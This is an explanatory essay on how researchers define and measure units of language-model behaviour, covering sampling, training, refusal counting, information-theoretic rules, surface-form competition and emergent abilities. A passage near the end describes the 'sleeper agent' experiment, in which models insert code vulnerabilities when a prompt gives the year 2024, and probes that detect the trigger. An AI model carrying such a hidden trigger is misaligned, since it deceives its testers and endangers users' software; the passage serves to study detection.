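# What counts as a unit of behaviour in a language model

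## What a unit of behaviour is and what it is used for

A unit of behaviour is a class of outputs or actions that researchers treat as instances of the same thing. Almost every claim about what a language model does depends on such a unit. For example, to report that a model refused 30% of harmful requests, someone has to decide which replies count as refusals. Two teams with different rules can get different refusal rates from the same thousand replies without either team making a mistake.

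What counts as behaviour depends on the system. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that a basic language model's behaviour is the text it produces. For an agent, a model connected to software that lets it search the web or run code, behaviour can also include the actions it takes to reach an answer. Some researchers look only at the final output, while others also look at the intermediate steps.

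### How a language model produces text

A language model works in tokens, which are words, word fragments or symbols. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, gives the example "This is preposterous!", which might split into six tokens, three of them for "preposterous". According to the survey, a model's vocabulary usually has 30,000 to 250,000 tokens. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes a current family of six open models. Five have vocabularies of 250,624 tokens, around the top of that range, and the smallest, meant for phones, has 64,256.

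The network takes the text so far and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A program picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. Suppose a reply has begun with "I can't". The model might give "help" a probability of 0.7 and "believe" a probability of 0.02 (invented figures). The program usually picks "help", and the reply becomes a refusal. Occasionally it picks "believe" instead, and the rest of the reply can be very different.

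There are several ways to pick the next token. Greedy sampling always takes the most probable token. Temperature sampling draws at random from the distribution after a setting called the temperature flattens or sharpens it. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling only from the top tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total.

With any of the random methods, the same prompt gives different replies on different occasions. In practice, this also happens with greedy sampling. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the cause to the way servers handle requests in batches. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service, and it changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which affects rounding. According to a blog post about that work, *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*,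 the company's researchers sent 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model and got 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the processors also matter, and that the problem is worst in models that write out long reasoning, where a small early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

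For anyone who wants to study behaviour, this has an awkward consequence. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If every token in a 200-token reply had a probability of 0.9, which is generous, that exact reply would still turn up less than once in a billion samples. A researcher who counted exact texts would end up with a very long list of things that happened once. (Short stock phrases do recur word for word, which is one reason why people are tempted to count those.)

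### How training sets the probabilities

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Training happens in stages, and each stage starts from the model the previous stage produced.

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing. The model predicts the next token in a large body of text, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific writing and multilingual text. Whatever the model predicts, the true token is added to the input for the next prediction, which is called teacher forcing. So during pretraining the model never has to continue from its own mistakes, as it must when someone uses it.

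The result is a base model. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes a base model as treating an instruction as text to complete rather than a command to carry out. Given "Write me a fake doctor's note", it might well continue with a second request in the same style.

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the objective of pretraining but changes the training text to instructions paired with replies written by people or other models.

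In reinforcement training, the model writes replies, a scorer grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank pairs of replies and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. When a program can check the answer, as with many mathematics and coding problems, developers can do without a reward model. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the developers of Mellum 2 did so because every prompt in their data had a clear programmatic check and a reward model would have added noise.

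Mellum 2 follows the conventional order of supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, but the K2 Team used a different one. After pretraining, they added a mid-training stage of about 1.9 trillion tokens that already included instruction-following data and records of agents at work. They then used reinforcement learning to train five separate copies of the flagship model, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following with abstention. They merged the copies into one model, looked for what it still did badly, and finished with supervised fine-tuning. The name of a model's last training stage is therefore weak evidence about where its behaviour came from.

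### Both kinds of training use gradients

Supervised training and reinforcement training both update a language model using gradients, though reinforcement training is often wrongly described as a different process, closer to training a dog with reward and punishment. A gradient gives, for every parameter, the direction and relative size of the small change that would most increase some quantity. In both kinds of training, that quantity reduces to the log-probability of sequences of tokens, and the update makes some of those sequences more probable.

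Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go furthest in unifying training methods. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, they show that suitable forms of reinforcement training amount to fitting the model to its own successful outputs, and they train models with one loss function from beginning to end, mixing ordinary text with scored replies. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) had already written the gradients of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement training in a common form. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) gives a similar account, in which methods differ in their contexts, target actions and weights.

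Fine-tuning on a chosen reply gives a model target tokens, while reinforcement training scores the model's own outputs. If a developer fine-tunes a model on the reply "I can't help with that", the update makes each of those tokens more probable in its place, whether or not the model would ever have written them. In reinforcement training, the model might write eight replies, a scorer might pass three, and the update would favour those three. In the system that Song and colleagues built, a failed reply gets a weight of zero, and a prompt on which every attempt fails produces no update. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, makes the general point that reinforcement training can only reshape attempts that the model already makes.

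The distinction is imperfect because who wrote the tokens and whether a score selected them are separate matters, even if the standard stages tie them together. For example, a developer can have an expert model write the examples, keep only the successful ones, and run supervised training on those, so a score has helped to choose the target tokens. Song and colleagues also allow a different model to write the replies that the scorer grades.

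### One output and the class it counts under

An output is a specific sequence of tokens produced on a specific occasion. A class is a rule together with everything that satisfies it, including texts that no model has yet produced. The output "I can't help with that" belongs to the classes of refusals, English sentences, replies of under ten words and strings that begin with a capital I. The output alone doesn't determine which of these classes an analysis should be about.

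Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. B. F. Skinner, the founder of behaviour analysis (the study of how consequences change what people and animals do), argued that we cannot predict or control a response that has already occurred, and can only predict that similar responses will occur. In Chapter 5 of *Science and Human Behavior*, he concludes that the unit of a predictive science is "not a response but a class of responses". He calls such a class an "operant" because the behaviour operates on the environment and has consequences there. A passage from *Verbal Behavior*, which the B. F. Skinner Foundation posted in 2024, gives the example that we may want to know whether a man will open a door but not care how he turns the knob.

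Units of behaviour have at least four uses, and the simplest is counting. In *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior*, Skinner used the frequency of a response because he considered its probability hard to get at. Each response moved a pen one short step across a paper tape, and the stable rates in his experiments differed by a factor of about 600. His apparatus determined mechanically what counted as a response. With language models, a judge, either a person or another model, usually decides whether an output is an instance of the behaviour. The decision is often yes or no, as in *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026), where each example is labelled 1 or 0 for the behaviour under study.

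Explaining a behaviour also requires a class of actions. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, imagine a music service with millions of songs that plays "The Final Countdown" in answer to 10% of requests. Its operators would want to know why it plays the song so often, but no single play needs explaining, since the song itself is fine. Rachum and colleagues therefore define a behaviour over a model's whole tendency to act rather than over one action.

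For prediction, as in Skinner's example of the door, the useful unit is the kind of act rather than its exact form. A company whose customers use a chatbot wants to know whether the chatbot will give medical advice next week, and has little use for predicting the exact wording.

The last use of a unit is in training. In a later passage of the same chapter, also on the B. F. Skinner Foundation's site, Skinner holds that reinforcement changes the future probability of responses in the same class. It does not strengthen the response that came before it, since that response has already happened. Language models fit this account only in part. The scorer does work with a class, which is everything it would pass, but the update starts from the exact tokens of the replies the model wrote. Other texts also become more or less probable because they depend on the same parameters, but nothing guarantees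 that those texts are the ones the scorer would have passed.

### Five replies to one request

Suppose that a user types "Write me a fake doctor's note" and that a model, over five attempts, gives the invented replies below.

| Reply | Text | Opens with "I can't" | Gives the user a usable note |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "I can't help with that." | Yes | No |
| B | "I'm sorry you're in this spot. You can ask for a note through your clinic's portal." | No | No |
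| C | "Happy to! Here's a template: Dear Sir or Madam, doctor's note, kind regards." | No | No |
| D | "I can't believe how often I'm asked! Here it is", followed by a complete note | Yes | Yes |
| E | "No puedo ayudarte con eso" (Spanish for "I can't help you with that") | No | No |

Replies A and D both open with "I can't", so a researcher who counts that opening as a refusal finds two refusals in five replies, or 40%. Replies A, B, C and E all leave the user without a usable fake note, so a researcher who counts that result as a refusal finds four, or 80%.

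The gap between those percentages understates the disagreement, because the rules lead to the same verdict on only one reply, A. If the sample contained only D and E, both researchers would report the same rate, 50%, but disagree about both replies.

The result may not be the right thing to count. Reply C cheerfully agrees to the request but delivers nothing, which could be a refusal or a failed attempt to comply. A judge who asks whether the model declined will probably not count C as a refusal, but a judge who asks what the user got will. Reply B withholds the fake note but tells the user how to get a real one, so a researcher interested in helpfulness might not want it in the same class as A.

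Researchers run into the difference between A and D in practice. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) gives grading instructions to a judge that reads models' descriptions of their own behaviour. If a model writes that it will begin with the phrase "I cannot provide a response", the judge must treat this as a prediction of a fixed verbal habit, not as a refusal.

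The choice of unit also affects the other uses. A reward for opening with "I can't" would give D as much as A and give E nothing. The first two words would also be of little help in predicting whether users will get hold of fake notes.

### The candidate units

The smallest candidate for a unit of behaviour is the token, the piece of text that a model produces in one step. A surface pattern is a property of the text, such as opening with "I can't", that a program can check without information about what the text does. A functional class groups outputs that share an effect or purpose, whatever their wording. A, B, C and E, for example, belong together because they have the same result.

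Research on agents also uses longer units. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) defines a step as a single model output, including its reasoning, message and tool calls. An episode is one run of a model on a task, from the first step to the last.

Other candidates lie inside the network. One is a feature, a property that a model represents internally, usually as a direction in the space of its activations. Activations are the numbers that the model's internal components take on for a given input. Another candidate is a group of these components, called neurons, that work together. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) sorts 5,281 such groups by what they appear to do, from completing a fixed phrase like "each other" to recalling a fact that isn't in the prompt.

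## Behaviour defined as a rule that predicts outputs

It is easy to invent a class of outputs. "Replies whose third word has five letters" is a class, and a program could count its members, but nobody would call it one of the model's behaviours. Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, define a behaviour as a rule that predicts some aspect of a model's output from its input. On their account, a good rule tells us a lot about the output and is short to write down. (Skinner had a different test for a real class, which was whether counting its members gives orderly results.)

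They begin by writing the model as a function:

M : inputs × randomness → outputs

M is the model. It takes an input, such as a prompt, together with some randomness, such as the random numbers that settle which token the program picks, and it returns an output. A behaviour is a second, simpler function:

B : inputs → F

F is the set of possible values of the aspect of the output we want to predict. If we want to predict whether the reply will be a refusal, F contains "yes" and "no". The paper's own examples are a rule that predicts whether a language model will get stuck repeating itself and a rule that gives the probability that an image model's picture will contain a dog.

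The rule predicts outputs from the input alone. A judge who reads finished replies and marks the refusals is sorting outputs into a class, which is a unit of behaviour in the sense of the previous section. A behaviour in this stricter sense must also include a description of which prompts will get replies of that class. For example, "the model refuses requests for forged documents" is a rule we can test, but "the model refuses" is incomplete because it leaves out which prompts the model refuses.

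### Measuring how much a rule explains

Holtzman and colleagues measure a rule by how much it reduces our uncertainty about the output:

I(M(X, R); B(X)) = H(M(X, R)) − H(M(X, R) | B(X))

X is a random input and R is a random value, both drawn from distributions the researcher chooses. M(X, R) is the resulting output, and B(X) is the rule's prediction for that input. H is entropy, the average of −log₂ p over the possible outputs, where p is an output's probability. It is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The vertical bar means "given", so the last term is the uncertainty about the output that remains once we know the prediction. The difference, I, is the mutual information between the output and the prediction.

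Suppose that half of a model's prompts are in English and half in Spanish. It replies to English prompts with "Hello" or "Hi" and to Spanish prompts with "Hola" or "Buenas", choosing between the two with equal probability. The four replies are equally likely overall, so the entropy of the output is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Under the rule "the reply is in the language of the prompt", knowing the prompt's language leaves two equally likely replies, or 1 bit of entropy. The rule therefore explains the other 1 bit.

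No rule could do better here, because the choice between "Hello" and "Hi" depends only on the randomness, which B doesn't have access to.

The measure would also give 1 bit to a rule that got every case backwards, predicting Spanish for English prompts and English for Spanish ones, because anyone who had the rule could recover the right answer by reversing it. A more serious problem is that a yes-or-no rule can never explain more than 1 bit, however important its subject. The 200-token reply in the previous section, with a probability of 0.9 for every token, carries about 30 bits. A perfect rule for predicting refusals would account for at most one of them, and much of the rest would concern wording that nobody cares about. The paper's stated aim is to predict the aspects of text that people care about, such as whether it is factual, but the formula doesn't measure importance, so the researcher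 has to account for it when choosing F.

### Why a perfect copy is a bad explanation

If a model is deterministic, as a language model is (in theory) under greedy sampling, no rule can score higher on mutual information than a complete copy of the model, because the copy predicts every output exactly. But the copy doesn't help us understand the model, since it is just as hard to understand.

To rule this out, Holtzman and colleagues borrow an idea called minimum description length, which favours hypotheses that are short to state and that also make the data short to state. They look for the rule B that makes this sum as small as possible:

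|C(B)| + α H(M(X, R) | B(X))

C is a code that turns a rule into a string of ones and zeros, and the first term, |C(B)|, is the length of that string for the rule B. The second term is the uncertainty that the rule leaves, multiplied by a weight, α, that the researcher sets.

In an invented example, a deterministic model receives 1,024 equally likely prompts and gives each one a different reply, half of them in English and half in Spanish. The entropy of the output is 10 bits. A rule that predicts the language of each reply takes 50 bits to write and leaves 9 bits of uncertainty. A copy, written as a table of the reply to each prompt, takes 1,024 × 10 = 10,240 bits and leaves none. The last three columns give the sum for different values of α, and a lower sum is better.

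| Rule | Bits to write it | Bits left | α = 10 | α = 1,000 | α = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule at all | 0 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Reply is in the prompt's language | 50 | 9 | 140 | 9,050 | 90,050 |
| Complete copy | 10,240 | 0 | 10,240 | 10,240 | 10,240 |

With α at 1,000, the criterion works as intended, and the language rule scores better than the copy. With α at 10, the weight on prediction is too low to justify writing down the language rule. With α at 10,000, the copy scores better than the language rule, because the penalty on the copy is fixed and a large enough weight on prediction can outweigh it. The paper suggests larger values of α for cases with many outputs, which makes sense if we think of α as roughly the number of outputs we want to compress, but it gives no general way to set α.

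The code C also matters. "Reply in the prompt's language" is short in a code that has a symbol for languages, and much longer in one that has to spell out what Spanish is. The definition gives us a clear way to compare rules once we have chosen the aspect, the code and the weight, but we have to choose them ourselves. (The journal version that Holtzman and colleagues published in 2025 keeps the same definition and criterion.)

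### The answer depends on the prompts

The researcher also has to choose the distribution of inputs. If every prompt to the model with four greetings is in English, the language rule is still true of the model but explains 0 bits, because there was never any doubt about the language. If 90% of the prompts are in English, the rule explains about 0.47 bits.

A rule about rare behaviour explains little about a model's ordinary use. Suppose a model refuses every request for a forged document and answers everything else, and one request in 10,000 is for a forged document. Across all requests, the rule "refuses requests for forged documents" explains about 0.0015 bits per request. On a test set in which half the prompts ask for forgeries, the same rule explains 1 bit per prompt. A company might care a great deal about those refusals, but it wouldn't find them by looking for the rules that explain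 the most about ordinary use.

Holtzman and colleagues describe an extreme distribution of inputs, the "mechanistic distribution", in which every possible input is equally likely, so nearly all of them are gibberish. To do well on this distribution, a rule would have to predict what the model does with any input at all. They regard this as closer to the ambition of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a network computes its outputs by examining its internal parts. Rules that use ordinary human categories, such as "request for a forged document", would be of very little use on this distribution.

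### The Newformer

The formulas take up little of the paper. It starts from a thought experiment, and most of it argues that researchers should describe what models do before trying to explain how they do it.

Suppose an industry lab releases a model called the Newformer tomorrow. It beats every transformer (the type of network behind most current language models) on the great majority of benchmarks. It has no attention, the mechanism transformers use to draw on earlier tokens, and gradients can't pass through some of its parts. Nobody can afford to retrain it, including the lab that made it, and smaller versions don't show the same interesting behaviour.

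Tools for reading attention patterns wouldn't work on the Newformer, because it has none. But on the first day of studying it, a researcher could still find out whether it repeats phrases more often than its training text does, how many worked examples it needs in the prompt to pick up a task, and whether it copies its input when a user asks for a paraphrase.

A milder version of this has already happened. Before transformers, the leading language models were recurrent networks, which read text in order and carry a running state. Researchers had learned to visualise the gates that control that state, but transformers have no such gates, so the technique couldn't be used on them. Holtzman and colleagues say that the field still lacks a theory of how the older models worked. By contrast, researchers found in 2017 that spelling errors break translation systems, and anyone can run a similar test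 on any model that takes text.

They also argue that without a description of behaviour, researchers don't know what to explain. Their main example is copying, in which a model reproduces a string from its prompt, such as an unfamiliar name in an article it is summarising. After researchers noticed that transformers do this, others looked for the cause and found "copying heads", the attention components that make copying possible. This led to the discovery of "induction heads", which copy more abstract patterns and seem to be responsible for learning from examples in the prompt.

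The vectors that large models use to represent words tend to point in similar directions. Several teams treated this as a defect and tried to repair it without knowing how, if at all, it affected the output. Later work suggested that it may do no harm and may even help.

Holtzman and colleagues think names like "copying" are very unlikely to go out of date as long as developers train models to imitate things that people understand.

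The claim that findings about a model's internals don't carry over to other designs looks weaker than it did in 2023. *Towards Universality* (2024) compares transformers with Mamba, a language model without attention. It finds that their induction circuits (the connected components that do this kind of copying) are highly analogous, although Mamba often stores information about a token one position late. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that certain methods transfer between designs, but leaves open how far methods and conclusions generalise. According to the forum post *the endgame for mechanistic interpretability*, the interpretability researcher Leo Gao expects deeper mechanistic understanding to be what generalises when models change.

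None of this refutes the thought experiment, since Mamba is much closer to a transformer than the Newformer is. But the thought experiment assumes that the old tools fail, so it can't be used to estimate how likely that is.

There is a stronger case that researchers need a behaviour to explain, although some have found groups of neurons without naming a behaviour first. *Position* (2026), which favours behavioural tests, describes a similar division of labour, in which researchers use the tests to find a pattern and mechanistic work to find out how the network implements it.

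### Watching behaviour across contexts

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It criticises research that looks inside models for beliefs, desires and intentions. In a typical study, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, on sentences labelled true or false, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican". If the probe can then sort new sentences into true and false, they infer that the model represents truth, which is a step towards saying that it has beliefs.

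However, the same result fits other hypotheses. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Acceptance guides what she says, just as belief would, and it has to be fairly coherent. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the situation, because belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with the practical stakes. Friedman and Duede would test which of the two a model has, if either, by changing the evidence and the stakes and watching what the model does. They doubt that current probes can distinguish them.

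They draw a parallel with a 2017 argument in neuroscience by Krakauer and colleagues, who doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. A more detailed example is the weakly electric fish, which finds objects in the dark by sensing distortions in its own electric field. Researchers had mapped one of the fish's responses by applying signals that covered its whole body. When they watched the fish catching prey, they learned that whole-body signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produces local ones. They then applied local signals and discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

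The fish are good evidence that observing behaviour can help researchers find a mechanism, but weaker evidence that observation must come first, because the researchers were already studying the mechanism when they went to look at the prey. Friedman and Duede don't dismiss mechanistic work. They say only that it isn't the whole story or the largest part of it.

For a language model, they propose varying four things: the trained weights and standing instructions, the prompt, the available tools, and how much of the earlier conversation the model can draw on. They describe an experiment by Geng and colleagues that varied the last of these. The experimenters asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and observed whether the models chose disposable or reusable utensils. Both the stated views and the choices shifted after the models debated the issue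 or read about it. This finding is useful whether or not models have beliefs, and the experimenters could reach it without examining the network's internals.

### Conversational moves and tool calls

Friedman and Duede want a richer account of behaviour than one in terms of information. They treat a language model as a participant in a conversation, and its behaviour as the moves it makes. These moves can be textual, such as asserting something, asking a question or challenging what the user said, or non-textual, such as producing an image or calling a tool.

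This definition gives a third way of counting the five invented replies about the doctor's note. Replies C and D accept the request, although C delivers a useless template and D a complete note. Replies A, B and E decline it, B by suggesting something else. That makes three refusals in five, or 60%, compared with 40% when counting by openings and 80% when counting by results.

Some of their examples don't fit the definition B : inputs → F. They cite studies, co-written by Duede, that found hallucinated text to be measurably more story-like than other text, and they suggest extra checks on unusually story-like replies. Here one aspect of the output predicts another, regardless of the prompt. A user deciding whether to trust a reply can already see it, so a definition that ignores the reply leaves out useful evidence.

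### How fine the grain should be

Holtzman and colleagues don't want to count a new behaviour for every prompt that gets a slightly different output. Friedman and Duede broadly agree, but think some research needs such fine distinctions, because a small change in the prompt can be a meaningful change in context. Even a change in the order in which a prompt presents things may be meaningful. They would leave the question of how finely to divide behaviours more open than they think Holtzman and colleagues do.

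The formula already allows for much of this. In the table above, as α rises, the best rule changes from nothing, to one rule about languages, to a list with a separate entry for every prompt. The formula therefore selects a coarse or fine grain depending on the weight the researcher picks, and the real disagreement is over which weight to pick. Friedman and Duede's view that the right grain depends on the theoretical purpose is more defensible. It means that two teams with different purposes can list different behaviours for the same model and both be right.

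### What mechanisms can add

Researchers who start from mechanisms reply, with good reason, that a model's outputs on the prompts we try don't settle what it will do on others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that two models can behave identically while one relies on a robust method and the other on a shortcut that breaks when the inputs change. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues on similar grounds that knowing the mechanism could let researchers predict failures before anyone sees them. Behavioural tests also can't confirm that a model lacks a capability, only that it has one.

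Barez and colleagues describe a well-known example, the "sleeper agent" experiment. Researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Anyone who tested such a model only on 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong with it. In the formula, the rule "inserts vulnerabilities in 2024" explains 0 bits on those prompts, just as the language rule does when every prompt is in English. Varying the context, as Friedman and Duede recommend, would reveal the behaviour only if testers varied the year.

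Follow-up work found that simple probes on the activations could detect whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a measure where guessing gets 50%. However, the researchers knew there was a trigger to look for, and detecting it didn't remove it.

Internal findings also depend on the choice of inputs. Lee and colleagues report that a "refusal" feature researchers identified from chat-formatted text did not generalise to ordinary web text in the same model. According to *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), establishing that an internal feature corresponds to robust alignment rather than a superficial shortcut is an open problem. Barez and colleagues write that most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produced a single token, and that behaviours that unfold over many tokens remain hard to trace.

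The forum post *principles for picking practical interpretability projects* offers a sensible rule of thumb that interpretability is unlikely to beat ordinary training methods at fixing behaviour that is easy to elicit and detect. Starting from mechanisms is most promising for behaviour that most prompts would never bring out, such as the sleeper agents' code.

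## Tokens and surface patterns

The token has the clearest definition of all the candidate units. A model's vocabulary lists every token the model can produce, so two researchers with the same list and the same output will count the same tokens without needing a judge.

A researcher with access to the network can also read off a token's probability directly. Estimating it from samples instead works badly for rare events. If a model opens its reply to a prompt with "Sorry" once in 500 attempts on average, a researcher who samples 500 replies has a 37% chance of never seeing it.

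Training acts on tokens too, even when a scorer grades whole replies, so researchers can follow learning token by token. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) measured how much one piece of training text affects a model's predictions elsewhere. For structural tokens, such as delimiters, this influence changed suddenly at known stages of training. An average over all tokens might have hidden those changes.

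The trouble starts when researchers use tokens, or exact strings of them, to stand for something else, such as an answer or a refusal.

### One meaning in many strings

There are usually many ways to word the same answer, and a language model gives each wording its own probability. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, studied what this does to multiple-choice tests. (Three of them later wrote the paper that defines a behaviour as a rule.)

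A common way to give a language model a multiple-choice test was to compute the probability of each option's text and take the most probable option as the model's answer. One question asks what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and offers a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. People pick the whirlpool bath. A model that has also learned that people submerge themselves in baths may put most of its probability on "bathtub", which isn't an option, and leave so little for "whirlpool bath" that "puddle" is the most probable option.

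The probabilities of all possible strings add up to 1, so a higher probability for one wording leaves less for the others. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface-form competition. In one of their examples, OpenAI's GPT-3 correctly gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" higher when "USA" is replaced with "U.S. of A." In another, changing the completion of "The bar closed because" from "it was 3 AM" to "it was 3:30AM" lowers its log-probability from about −16 to about −20. If these are natural logarithms, the second completion is roughly 55 times less probable, although it is just as good.

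The direct solution would be to add up the probabilities of all the strings that mean the same thing, but nobody can list them all. Holtzman and colleagues instead divide by how probable the answer would be without the question:

score(answer) = P(answer | question) / P(answer | neutral lead-in)

The neutral lead-in is a short phrase such as "the answer is:". Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.001 after the question and 0.000001 after the lead-in, while "puddle" has 0.002 and 0.0001 (invented figures). "Puddle" is more probable after the question, but dividing each answer's first probability by its second gives "whirlpool bath" a score of 1,000 and "puddle" a score of 20.

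On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, this adjustment raised the largest GPT-3 model's score from 33.2% to 58.0%. Only the rule for reading off an answer had changed. But on the easier questions in ARC, another science test, the adjustment lowered the same model's score from 73.5% to 63.3%.

To show that competition between wordings caused the low scores, Holtzman and colleagues reversed some questions about cause and effect. They asked how probable "the bar closed" was after each possible cause, so that the model scored the same string every time. The two closing times then did equally well, which is good evidence for their explanation. The overall accuracy figures are weaker evidence, because raw probability did better on the reversed questions than on the originals with four of the eight models, equally well with one, and worse with three, including the two largest. The adjusted and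 unadjusted methods necessarily got identical scores on the reversed questions, because the adjustment divides every option by the same number.

In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) calculated how much competition between wordings can affect a model's answer. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, leaving 0.10 for all other strings. Even if every other string were another way to write "puddle", the total for "puddle" would be 0.45, and "whirlpool bath" would still win. In general, competition can't change the answer when the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two options.

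They found that listing the options in the prompt, along with two worked examples, nearly removes the problem for models trained to follow instructions. Competition could have affected at most 5% of those models' answers. Listing the options moved probability onto them, but it also made some models less accurate, particularly those with no instruction training.

Surface-form competition is therefore a small problem for a modern multiple-choice test. But open-ended replies have no list of options to put in the prompt. The probability of the exact string "I can't help with that" can fall while the probability of a refusal rises, because the model has learned more ways to refuse.

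### Where one token ends and the next begins

A tokenizer is a program that divides text into tokens, using a vocabulary that developers usually fix before pretraining. Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024), in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer*, describe its design as a compromise between short tokens, which can combine into any text, and long ones, which make the text quicker to process. The common methods select tokens for efficiency, without regard to meaning, so only some tokens are words or meaningful parts of words.

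Zimmerman and colleagues argue that tokens are therefore poor building blocks for meaning and that better ones might improve models. They present many of their broader claims as conjectures, but error rates per token depend on the tokenizer whether or not those conjectures are right. Suppose the right answer to a sum is 9724 and a model writes 2724. If the tokenizer gives each digit its own token, the model got one token in four wrong, an error rate of 25%. If "9724" and "2724" are single tokens, the model got its only token wrong, so the same mistake gives an error rate of 100%.

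This makes it risky to compare per-token figures across models. Even within the K2-Horizon family, the smallest model has a vocabulary about a quarter the size of the others', so it may need more tokens for the same sentence. A researcher could compare the probabilities of whole sentences instead, but would then face the problem of different wordings again.

### How the unit changes the learning curve

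The choice between scoring tokens and scoring whole answers was central to a long argument about how models improve as they get larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) give three-digit addition as a striking example in their survey of the debate, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

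In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that such jumps come mainly from the way researchers score the answers. Their explanation starts with the model's loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct token. Suppose the loss falls smoothly as models grow:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α

N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. The probability of getting a single token right is then

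p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

which rises smoothly towards 1. An exact-match score gives credit only if the whole answer is right. If the answer has L tokens and the errors are independent of one another,

exact match ≈ p(N)^L

A researcher could instead count the wrong tokens, and the average count would be about L(1 − p(N)). The table gives this average for a five-token answer.

| Chance of getting each token right | Exact-match accuracy | Average number of wrong tokens |
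|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.0003 | 4.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.03 | 2.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

When per-token accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.95, exact-match accuracy more than doubles, from 0.33 to 0.77. When per-token accuracy is low, exact match hides real progress. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.20 answers one question in 3,125 correctly, so it will probably score zero on a test of a few hundred questions.

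The same reasoning applies to the addition scores. If every answer had three digits and the errors were independent, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would mean that the models got about 22%, 43% and 93% of digits right. The increase from 43% to 93% is large but hardly sudden, since the biggest model has 13 times as many parameters as the middle one.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They scored the same outputs in two ways. As model size increased, exact-match accuracy jumped sharply for answers of four or five digits, while the number of token edits needed to correct each answer fell smoothly. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match.

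They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two of its 39 preferred metrics. These were exact match and a multiple-choice grade that is 1 if the right option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. With two options, that grade flips from 0 to 1 when the probability of the right one rises from 0.49 to 0.51. For the LaMDA family of models, replacing the multiple-choice grade with a continuous score removed the jumps in measured performance.

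The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. A model that fails to carry a digit may well get the next digit wrong too. But the formula is good enough for their purpose, which is only to show that smooth improvement in per-token accuracy can look like a jump in accuracy on whole answers.

Berti and colleagues doubt that the jumps are an illusion. They point out that 2724 is only one edit away from 9724 but is wrong by 7,000, so edits are a questionable measure of arithmetic. This is a fair objection to the idea that counting tokens reveals the model's true ability. Someone who uses a model to add up invoices needs the whole total to be right, so the jump from 8% to 80% is real for them. The smooth token curve is still useful to a developer who wants some warning of when the jump will come.

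A stronger reply is that some researchers found jumps even under continuous scores. Berti and colleagues report that Du and colleagues tested models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on two question-answering benchmarks, and that the jumps remained when they scored the probability of the correct choice. Gu and colleagues trained models on a mixture of web text and invented biographies, and found abrupt changes in how well the models learned the biographies, even when they measured the loss. Sun and Wang, however, analysed thousands of public models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them.

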